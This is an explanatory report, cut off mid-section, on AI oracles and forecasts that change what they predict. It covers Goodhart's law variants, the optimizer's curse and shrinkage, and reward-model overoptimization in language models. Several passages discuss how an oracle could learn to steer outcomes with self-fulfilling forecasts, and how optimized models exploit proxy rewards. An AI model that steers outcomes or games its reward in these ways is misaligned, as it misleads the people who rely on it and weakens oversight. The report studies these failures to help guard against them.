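# When acting on an AI oracle's forecasts changes what they forecast: proxy failures and safeguards

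## What an oracle is and why acting on its forecasts can spoil them

In writing on artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It doesn't place trades, send emails or run machinery. Someone might ask it whether a certain bank will survive the year, or how many patients a hospital will admit in March. It returns a number, often a probability, and people decide what to do in response.

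The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle", according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, and they worried that a system well past that level would shape the future by goals its designers had got wrong. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they looked at a more limited system, the oracle. Its appeal is that a person has to read its answer and act on it before very much happens. They concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but is still potentially dangerous.

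The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised some of the doubts earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that finding a good answer among all possible responses takes a powerful search, and that something has to direct the search. He was replying to people who reinvent the idea of an oracle, who tend to open by claiming that it would need no goals because it would "just" answer questions. He also asked whether the oracle would consider the effects of its answers once people have them, and whether it would weigh those effects as its users would.

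### A forecast is not yet a decision

In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Holden Karnofsky, the charity evaluator's co-founder, made a simple case for oracles. If a computer can predict how the world will respond to different actions, its designers can have it report those predictions and leave the acting to others. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, answered that the calculation itself might be dangerous, because a system could turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check its answer. A less dramatic problem starts after the oracle has answered, when people use the answer.

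A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Making a decision also requires a list of options and some view of which outcomes are worth having. Two people can accept the same 30% chance of rain and sensibly do different things if one of them has hay lying in the field.

An ordinary forecast depends on a guess about what everyone will do, including the person reading it. Suppose an oracle puts the chance of a flood in a riverside town at 10%, and the figure is that low because the town always puts up its barriers when the river rises. If the mayor sees the 10% and decides to leave the barriers in the shed, that decision raises the chance of a flood above 10%. The mayor needed one forecast with the barriers and another without.

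### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Economists know this kind of problem as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." Critics later used the remark against the Thatcher government, which tried to run monetary policy by setting targets for the money supply.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the shorter form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers often cite two related ideas alongside it. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it. The Lucas critique, which the economist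 Robert Lucas published in 1976, is that we cannot predict a new policy's effects from relationships in past data alone, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

Goodhart's own wording is broader than the popular version of his law, which suggests cheating, such as teachers drilling for the exam or hospitals discharging patients early to shorten the average stay. His wording is also more useful for forecasts because it covers statistical regularities, and an oracle's track record is one. For example, events the oracle gave an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. But the record usually comes from a period when few people were acting on the forecasts, so it is weak evidence of how accurate they will be when many people are.

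A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about, the target. In this report, the proxy is usually the forecast. A Goodhart failure occurs when a proxy stops tracking its target because someone selects or acts on the proxy. A hospital that ranks its wards by a model's forecast of readmissions and pays bonuses based on the ranking risks a Goodhart failure, even if every nurse is honest and the model forecast very well last year.

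### How to score a forecast, and what the score assumes

One way to try to avoid these problems is to reward the oracle only for accuracy. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that a forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. The most common is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If *p* is the reported probability and *x* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the forecaster's loss is (*p* − *x*)², and lower is better.

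Take a forecaster who believes that a bank has a 70% chance of surviving the year.

- Reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.
- Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

So exaggeration costs 0.04 on average. The result holds in general. For a forecaster with belief *q*, the expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

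The forecaster can't change the second term on the right, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. If the loss were the plain distance between *p* and *x*, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

The derivation tacitly assumes that *q* stays fixed while *p* varies, meaning that the report does not affect the event. For a bank, that may well be false. Suppose that depositors read the forecast, and that a published 90% reassures them enough to raise the real chance of survival to 90%. The expected loss is then 0.9 × (0.1)² + 0.1 × (0.9)² = 0.09, far lower than the 0.21 expected from an honest 70% if publishing it changed nothing. If instead a published 10% starts a run and cuts the bank's chance of survival to 10%, the expected loss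 is again 0.09, so the forecast that causes the run gets as good an expected Brier score as the one that reassures depositors.

### Can a public prediction about people be right?

Social scientists debated this problem well before AI oracles. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the essay by sociologist Robert Merton that gave the phenomenon its name, uses a bank run as its main example. Depositors hear a false rumour that their bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail and the rumour come true. Merton thought this was peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

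In 1936 he had described the opposite case, a self-defeating prediction, which fails because people heard it. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and that workers would grow ever more miserable. Partly because socialists spread this prediction, workers organised, and their organising slowed the process Marx had foreseen.

Together, the two make it doubtful that any public forecast of human behaviour can be correct, except by luck. A pollster who knows that voters will react to the published figure can try to adjust it for their reaction. But voters will react slightly differently to the adjusted figure, which calls for another adjustment, and there is no obvious reason for the adjustments to end.

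Two papers published in 1954 examined whether a forecast can come true when people react to it. Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, considered voters who drift towards or away from the predicted winner. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a market where producers respond to a published price forecast. Both papers found that, as long as people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published (a fixed point, in mathematical terms).

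This did answer the sceptics, but more narrowly than it may seem. To find the right figure, the forecaster has to know how people will react. There may also be several such figures, and the proofs don't show that the forecaster will choose the one the public would prefer. That hardly matters to a pollster who only wants to avoid embarrassment, but it matters much more if the forecaster is a powerful machine and the forecast is about a war.

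### Early warnings about oracles

The LessWrong thread *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* (April 2011) connected this problem to AI. Its opening post proposed a pure sequence predictor, a program that takes in a series of data and outputs what comes next, and called it "not dangerous in itself". A commenter, roystgnr, disagreed. At first, roystgnr argued, the predictor only has to find a rule that gives the next item from the earlier ones. Once people use its predictions, the fifth item depends on both the first four and what the predictor said the fifth would be, so even a good rule begins to give wrong answers. Any rule that corrects the error has to include the prediction itself as an input, and the predictor then looks for a prediction that remains correct after people hear it.

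The examples in the comment still hold up. The question of what the stock market will do tomorrow probably has a much less stable answer if everyone has heard a superintelligent forecast than it would in a world without oracles. A list of people likely to kill someone tomorrow gets longer if the police receive it first and send armed teams to break down those people's doors. Publishing a high probability of world war gives governments that believe it a reason to arm or to strike first.

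Not everyone in the thread accepted that this made predictors dangerous. One participant objected that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity, only applies a formula and does not try to reduce its own error or make its predictions come true. Muehlhauser (2012), by contrast, argued in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* that a strong enough predictor with enough data will have a model of the world that includes the predictor being asked the current question. The probability it gives will then depend on the effects of giving it, and the system will in effect select predictions that make themselves accurate.

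The two sides were partly talking about different machines. Any forecaster, however capable, can change an outcome by releasing a forecast, because people may act on what they read. Whether it also comes to favour forecasts that succeed by changing the outcome depends on how its designers built and trained it, and Muehlhauser's argument does not show that every design must lead to this.

### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

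For years, discussions of oracles were about machines that did not exist. Such machines now exist, at least for ordinary questions about the near future. They are usually compared with "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's word for a small group of people with unusually good forecasting records. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known comparison, a benchmark on which AI systems and people assign probabilities to events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark.

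Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best specialised AI forecasters scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61.

On this scale, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50. The scores are not percentages of correct answers. Harford's description of the scale fits the formula 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)), by which 68.9 would correspond to an average Brier score of about 0.097.

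The index also depends heavily on the questions. A forecaster whose probabilities are always exactly right would have an average Brier score of 0.21, as worked out above, and an index of about 54 on questions where the true probability is 70%. On questions where it is 90%, the same forecaster's index would be 70. Since the questions alone can produce a sixteen-point gap, a difference of 0.1 between two groups means little unless they answered the same ones.

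The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer ones. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but warns that the comparison rests on "a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". It interprets its results as evidence of parity, not of an AI lead. In July it promised a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

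Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, goes further. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. Some AI systems may also be relying on market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices that the testers showed it.

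A separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline, because humans are still taking part. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot, so "about level" seems fair for the top end, and perhaps slightly generous to the bots.

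Price and speed may matter more than small gains in accuracy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecaster will answer almost any question on demand. However, in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" People can now use forecasts for far more decisions than before.

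The contests come close to meeting the assumption behind the Brier score, which is that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A bot's forecast of next month's exchange rate goes to a leaderboard, and hardly anyone trades on it. If a central bank asked the same system the same question and set interest rates based on the answer, its decision could move the exchange rate. Neither contest has tested the system under those conditions.

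## How to tell which failure is at work

A forecast can go wrong in use for several reasons, and the cure for one often does nothing for another. If a manager chose a project because its forecast was the highest of fifty, it makes sense to mark the forecast down. If a forecast of quiet roads failed because thousands of drivers read it and set off, marking it down misses the cause. To find the cause, it helps to follow a forecast from the oracle onwards:

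oracle → forecast → reader → action → outcome → score

If developers use the score for training, the path loops back to the oracle. Standard machine learning leaves out the middle of this path and assumes the outcome would have happened anyway. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows the difference as one extra arrow in a causal diagram, from the prediction to the outcome. For instance, a bank's estimate of a client's creditworthiness determines the client's interest rate, which changes the client's finances. The property site Zillow's price estimates affect what houses sell for.

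### Three questions, in order

1. Selection: does the user pick among options by their forecasts?
2. Reaction: does releasing the forecast change the outcome?
3. Training: does anyone train or select the oracle on scores that its own forecasts affect?

Selection comes first because it can cause problems even when nobody else sees the forecasts and they don't affect the outcome. Using a cut-off counts as selection, so a bank is selecting if it lends to everyone with a forecast default risk below 5%. A hospital that asks only how many patients to expect in March is not.

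How much a forecast changes the outcome depends on how many people use it and how much they trust it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that a traffic service with millions of users can change the traffic, while one that shares the market with a competitor has less effect. A model that is harmless in a trial can therefore become disruptive once more people use it or trust it.

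Old records may not show which failure is at work. They must at least include each forecast, its inputs and the outcome. Even that may not be enough if the forecast was a smooth, fixed function of the inputs, because the forecast then changes only when the inputs do, and either could have affected the outcome. It helps if the system added some randomness or gave only coarse answers, such as red, amber and green, because two nearly identical cases will then sometimes have received different forecasts.

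Training usually matters only if the forecast changes the outcome, because otherwise the forecast can't affect its own score. Lending is an exception because a lender that uses a model to approve loans later gets data only on the loans it approved, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. If the model rejects a sound borrower, the mistake never appears in that data.

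Steering (choosing a forecast for the outcome it brings about) is still possible if the answer to the training question is no. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes ways this could happen. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Or it might learn only from historical data and then be used where it knows it can influence the outcome.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

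The usual classification of proxy failures comes from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They imagine a "regulator" who cares about a goal *G* but can only see a metric *M*, and acts on *M*. For an oracle, *M* is usually the forecast and the regulator is whoever uses it.

In **regressional** failure, the metric *M* equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high *M* also selects for lucky noise. For example, if a fund buys the ten companies with the highest forecast profits, those companies will tend to earn less than forecast (decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse). Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both can be right, because the gap between forecast and result remains, but a user who knows how noisy the forecasts are can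 allow for it.

The kind of noise matters, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, higher scores among the top-scoring options go with lower true values.

In an **extremal** failure, selection pushes the user into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, an oracle that has only seen shops with up to twenty staff forecasts record profits for a shop with two hundred. The old relationship may have been a simplification that worked well enough in the ordinary range, or the world may work differently beyond some point, just as wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

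In a **causal** failure, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. The mayor who left the flood barriers in the shed because of a low forecast caused this kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which slow the wind if enough of them are built where a model predicts it is windy. They stress that this can happen even if the regulator misunderstood nothing beforehand.

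In an **adversarial** failure, another agent with different goals breaks the relationship between the proxy and the outcome it stands for. For example, borrowers who learn that an oracle uses payment patterns rearrange their payments to get a better forecast without becoming any safer to lend to. The regulator may have created the motive, as in the possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

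| Variant | Question that exposes it | What it tends to leave in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection | Chosen options do worse than forecast, although forecasts for all the options together show no bias |
| Extremal | Selection | Errors are small for ordinary options and jump for options unlike any in the track record |
| Causal | Reaction | Similar cases turn out differently depending on whether anyone released a forecast |
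| Adversarial | Reaction, sometimes training | Inputs bunch just on the good side of a cut-off, or the measured outcome improves while independent measures do not |

Steering has no row of its own. If an oracle has aims and chooses forecasts to serve them, the adversarial row fits. But developers who keep the best-scoring of several versions may end up with one that steers, even if none of them has aims. This second case looks more like a causal failure, with the developers as the regulator.

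Different failures can also produce similar data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies language models optimized heavily for a score from another model, which stands in for a better judge. It notes that in its experiments a causal failure would behave much like a regressional one. Suppose that longer answers tend to be better, but only because well-informed writers produce answers that are both long and good. Selecting for length then raises the score without improving quality, which is also what noise would do. Telling the two failures apart usually requires an intervention, such as withholding a few forecasts and comparing the outcomes.

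### When the forecast is right and the result is worse

Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to detect, because checking them against outcomes may show no error. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient may then die because of that decision.

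Suppose a hundred patients each get a forecast of a 90% chance of death. With full treatment 60 of them would die, and without it 90 would. The doctors believe the forecast and stop treatment, and 90 patients die. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the patients given a 90% chance of death died, but 30 of them would have lived with full treatment.

The forecast is a proxy for the patients' chances, and it still matches what happens to them. The hospital may also use the forecast's accuracy as a proxy for the model's usefulness, and that proxy has failed badly.

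By contrast, the forecast in the same paper's other hospital example looks wrong because it helped. A model warns that a patient is likely to be readmitted, so a nurse follows up, which keeps the patient well. A hospital that judged both models by accuracy alone would keep the one that led to deaths and drop the one that helped patients. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that "accuracy" becomes ambiguous once people use predictions to allocate help. In the readmission case, it could mean matching what would have happened without the nurse's follow-up or what happened after it.

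A forecaster can be well calibrated even when its forecasts change the events they predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an event whose true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster that switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, and it passes any calibration test that treats almost identical forecasts almost identically.

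From the data alone, this forecaster seems to be honestly forecasting a coin toss. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as from always saying 50% about a fair coin. If it had said 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the error would have been 0.01. So the forecasts largely made the event unpredictable, and no one could tell this from the calibration record.

### Is performative prediction just Goodhart's law renamed?

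A performative forecast influences the outcome it forecasts. Goodhart's law also concerns what happens when people act on a number, so readers may wonder whether the newer term adds anything.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a February 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, denies that performative prediction is "merely a re-packaging of Goodhart's Law", because a forecast can change the world without anyone deliberately manipulating a measure. For example, when a navigation system names the fastest route, so many drivers may take it that it stops being the fastest, though none of them is trying to manipulate the system. The survey accepts that some performative effects are examples of Goodhart's law. Customers may rearrange their finances to get a better result from a credit model, and a family may buy books on learning that a model of student success counts the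 books in the home.

In *Goodhard's Law*, the blogger kiwidamien gives a similar example of the other kind of failure. He imagines a model that predicts New York taxi times with a typical error of about two minutes. Once people act on such a model to get better results, it may stop being trustworthy, which kiwidamien calls the machine-learning version of Goodhart's law.

The survey's argument is a good one against the popular slogan, with its hint of cheating. It fails against Manheim and Garrabrant, whose causal variant needs no cheat. The wind isn't trying to defeat anybody's windmills. Drivers who fill up a quiet road are doing by accident what the windmills do to the wind, so on this definition kiwidamien is right about traffic. (One could also call the drivers adversarial, since they have goals of their own, but that seems a strange word for people trying to get home.)

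A better reason to keep the two ideas apart is that Goodhart's law describes a relationship that collapses under use, while some relationships get stronger. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's distinction between three grades of performativity. In the mildest, people use a model. In the next, using it changes what they do. In the strongest, which MacKenzie named "Barnesian", using the model makes the world more like it. The standard example is the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing financial options. Option prices came to fit the model partly because traders used it. This is the reverse of a Goodhart failure, because acting on the proxy made it track its target better.

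A regressional failure can also occur when no forecast influences any outcome, for example when someone reads fifty sealed forecasts and picks the highest.

A defender of the renaming view could perhaps bring self-fulfilling forecasts back under Goodhart's law by saying that the failed proxy is accuracy. That seems fair when someone chose the model for its accuracy, as in the hospital that kept a deadly model because of its excellent record. But applying this argument to every self-fulfilling forecast stretches the law to cover almost any accurate forecast that led to a bad decision, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

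### Sorting three cases

Suppose a company asks a private oracle for the likely return on each of forty investment plans and funds the plan with the highest forecast. The company is using the forecasts to select a plan. Reactions to the forecasts shouldn't change the returns, provided that the figures stay in the boardroom and each forecast already assumes that the company will fund the plan. Nobody retrains the oracle on the results. The most likely problem is therefore regressional, and the winning plan will probably return less than forecast. If the winner's forecast is 60% and no plan in the track record made more than 15%, the company should also worry about an extremal failure. If the managers who wrote the plans knew which details would raise the forecast, it should also check for an adversarial failure.

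A city publishes expected travel times for two roads, using a model fitted once to last year's traffic. Drivers choose the road that looks faster, so selection and reaction are both present, but training is not. The recommended road will tend to be slower than forecast, but that alone doesn't prove that the drivers caused the delay. A road may have the shorter forecast partly because the model underestimated its travel time, so a regressional failure would look similar. The number of drivers who follow the forecast helps distinguish the two failures. If only ten do, their cars can hardly explain the delay. If the delay grows as ten thousand more join them, and the other road becomes faster than forecast, the failure is mostly causal.

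A lender charges more to borrowers with a higher forecast risk of default, and retrains its oracle every month on its own lending record. Suppose it accepts every applicant, so there is no selection. Higher interest makes loans harder to repay, and in one group of borrowers the true default rate is 4% plus half of whatever the oracle forecast. If the oracle first forecasts 6%, 7% default. The retrained oracle forecasts 7%, and 7.5% default. The forecast and the default rate eventually settle at 8%, where the forecast is exactly right but the default rate is twice what it would have been at the lowest interest rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model.

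The answers to the questions about reaction and training are both yes, and the lender's improving record isn't reassuring. So far, though, the oracle is only fitting the latest data. If the lender began keeping whichever version had the best live score, it could end up choosing one that steers outcomes. A version that always reported 0% would be wrong, but the resulting cheap loans would cut defaults to 4%, giving it an expected Brier loss of 0.04, against about 0.074 for the correct forecast of 8%. Borrowers would benefit in this case, but only by luck, because the score doesn't measure their interests.

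## Choosing the plan with the best forecast

Even if the company's oracle is unbiased, it will usually have overestimated the plan with the highest of forty forecasts, so the company should expect disappointment if it funds that plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Suppose each forecast is right on average. Call the plan with the highest forecast the winner and the plan with the highest true value the best plan (they may be the same). The winner's forecast is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. So

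(winner's forecast − winner's true value) ≥ (best plan's forecast − best plan's true value).

The right-hand side averages zero, because which plan is truly best doesn't depend on the oracle's errors. The left-hand side is the company's disappointment, which therefore averages zero or more, and exactly zero only if the best plan always gets the highest forecast. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

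### A hundred plans

The size of the disappointment depends on the number of plans and the noise in the forecasts. Suppose there are 100 plans, and each plan's true value is how much more or less it earns than an average plan, perhaps in millions of pounds. These values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so are the oracle's errors.

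Each forecast is a true value plus an error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest forecast averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. True value and error have the same distribution, so on average the winning plan is worth half its forecast, or about 1.77, and the other half is error.

| Plans | Winner's average forecast | Winner's average true value | Average disappointment |
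|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The company with 10,000 plans is the most disappointed, but it also ends up with the best plan. A wider search is worthwhile as long as the errors behave like this, but it is risky to rely on the winning plan's forecast because it tends to be too high.

Smith and Winkler began with a harsher case, in which all the plans are equally good and the chosen plan's lead is pure noise. The average disappointment is then 0.85 standard deviations of the forecast error with three plans and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the plans truly differ in value, because the best one is chosen more often, but more slowly than they first reported. For three plans spaced one standard deviation apart, their 2006 paper gave a disappointment of 0.22. They corrected this to 0.54 in 2007, after a consultant spotted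 a mistake in the simulation. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the uncorrected numbers.

The curse comes from errors specific to individual plans. Errors that all the plans share do much less harm. If the oracle overestimates how well the whole economy will do, all forty forecasts rise together and their order stays the same.

### Marking the winner down

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a forecast as noisy evidence and combine it with what the user already knew about plans of that kind. Statisticians call the result shrinkage, because it pulls each forecast towards the average. If values and errors are independent and normal, and the forecasts are unbiased, the best estimate of a plan's value is

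average + (forecast − average) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

In the example the fraction is ½, so a forecast of 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is what the winner is worth on average. The user doesn't need to correct further for the number of plans, because the estimate is right for any plan given its forecast, including the one with the highest forecast.

If every forecast is equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. It can still change the decision, because a plan that costs 2.5 to carry out looks worthwhile at a forecast of 3.55 but not after shrinkage to 1.77. When some forecasts are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the ranking. Suppose plan A has a forecast of 3.0 with an error variance of 1, and plan B has a forecast of 2.4 with an error variance of 0.25. Shrinkage halves A's forecast to 1.5 but reduces B's by only a fifth, to 1.92, so B now ranks higher.

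Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy needs probabilities, which the user has to get from somewhere. The oracle's track record helps to estimate them. If past errors have a variance of 1 and the current forecasts have a variance of 2, the true values account for the remaining 1. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis is based on this idea of estimating the spread of the true values from the whole batch. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, and that the blogger did too in a paper a year later.

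A wrong guess about the spread of true values can make the user overestimate the chosen plan, even after correcting its forecast. Suppose the user assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the actual figure is 0.5. The best of 100 forecasts will average about 2.80, and the user will reduce it to 1.40, but the plan will be worth about 0.56.

### When the errors get worse at the top

Shrinkage also assumes that the oracle's error on the winning plan will be similar to its past errors. That stops being true in an extremal failure. If the oracle has only seen small shops, we can't tell from its record whether to halve its forecast for a shop with two hundred staff or divide it by ten. A wider search also turns up more strange plans, and the ones the oracle badly overestimates rank near the top.

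Errors can also have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one forecast in a thousand is garbage, a random figure between 100 and 1,000 unrelated to the plan. With 100 plans, there is about a 10% chance that at least one forecast is garbage, and the chosen plan's average true value falls only from 1.77 to 1.60. With 1,000 plans, it is 0.84. With 10,000 plans, a garbage forecast almost always wins, so the company is effectively choosing at random. Halving the forecast doesn't correct for these errors, because a user who halves a garbage forecast of 500 still expects 250.

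Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens in general. In one of their models the user accepts any plan whose forecast exceeds a threshold, and the threshold keeps rising. The average true value of the accepted plans falls back to that of a random plan if

- values and errors are independent, and the values have a finite average;
- the errors are "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which a very large sum of two errors is nearly always due to one huge error;
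- very high values are sufficiently rarer than errors of the same size (the ratio of their probabilities has to fall faster than one over the size).

They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, since the user ends up no better off than without the forecasts, but not necessarily worse off. The average true value instead rises without limit if plans can be arbitrarily good and the errors are independent of the values and have very light tails, as normal errors do.

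Independence matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal and the oracle is exactly right about every plan worth more than 1 or less than −1. Its forecasts for the mediocre plans in between are right on average but noisy. All the errors are light-tailed, yet the very highest forecasts nearly all belong to mediocre plans, because a large error on an ordinary plan is more likely than a truly extraordinary plan. However high the threshold goes, the accepted plans are worth no more than about 1 on average. (The paper puts the limit at 0. It should be 1, since even among the noisy plans a very high forecast favours the better ones.)

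*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger claim about how much information a fixed objective must contain about its designers' wishes before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. The amount grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs on its list. The agent needs many because most will turn out to be unattainable. For a software agent running a power grid, the paper suggests that the objective could need millions or billions of terabytes of information.

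The paper's main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a similar one. A second version lets outcomes within a cluster share one value, but still allows no learning between clusters. Predictors are useful largely because they learn from similar cases, so the terabyte figure is hard to take literally. The paper's other main result is more encouraging. It shows that even with very little information, some proxy does better than acting with no information, provided the agent optimizes it gently enough.

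### Predictors of human approval

The best measurements of this failure come from reward models, which learn to predict human approval from people's choices between pairs of a language model's answers. Developers can then use a method called best-of-*n*, in which they generate *n* answers (the plans) and keep the one with the highest score (the forecast).

Asking people to judge thousands of answers is expensive, so for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in 2022, OpenAI researchers used a large reward model as the judge. They trained smaller proxies on its preferences and selected answers by the proxies' scores. As *n* grew, the judge's score first rose and then fell. It closely followed the curve

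judge's score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where zero is the score of an unselected answer and *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. For best-of-*n*, *d* is the square root of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and past *d* = α/β the chosen answer is worse than a random one. The researchers settled on the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

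Independent, normally distributed noise can't produce the fall, because under the shrinkage formula the expected true value always rises with the forecast. The researchers suspected that the fall was mostly due to extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers were always better in a proxy's training data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra length stops helping.

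Developers often try to prevent the fall by penalising a language model during training for departing from its original behaviour. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty acted like stopping training early, and did not improve the judge's score at a given distance from the original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a penalty may not help at all if the scores have heavy tails. A model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer with an extremely high score, which gives it a high average score with almost no penalty.

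However, the two open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They think the fall in the 2022 curves came from errors that depend on the true quality of the answer. If so, the fall would be closer to their example with the mediocre plans than to the one with the garbage forecasts.

Training a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar curve fits these methods.

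In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true score of best-of-*n* either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once. A user who has found a peak therefore needn't look for another. But the score can also fall first and then rise, so an early fall doesn't always mean that the search should stop.

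The more the proxy has learned, the higher the peak can be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that in a simplified model the gain over a random answer grows at most like √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the square of the distance *d*. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, selecting harder no longer raises this limit.

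They tested the part about data with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. The peak followed √log *M* closely, although log *M* fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. Either way, results improve slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%.

In all these experiments on selecting answers, a model rather than a person was the judge, so the experiments can't reveal errors that the judge and the proxy share.

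### What the user can do

Shrinkage deals with ordinary noise and has almost no downside, so the user should apply it in any case. The other measures mostly address extremal and heavy-tailed errors, and using any of them loses some value when the forecasts are good.

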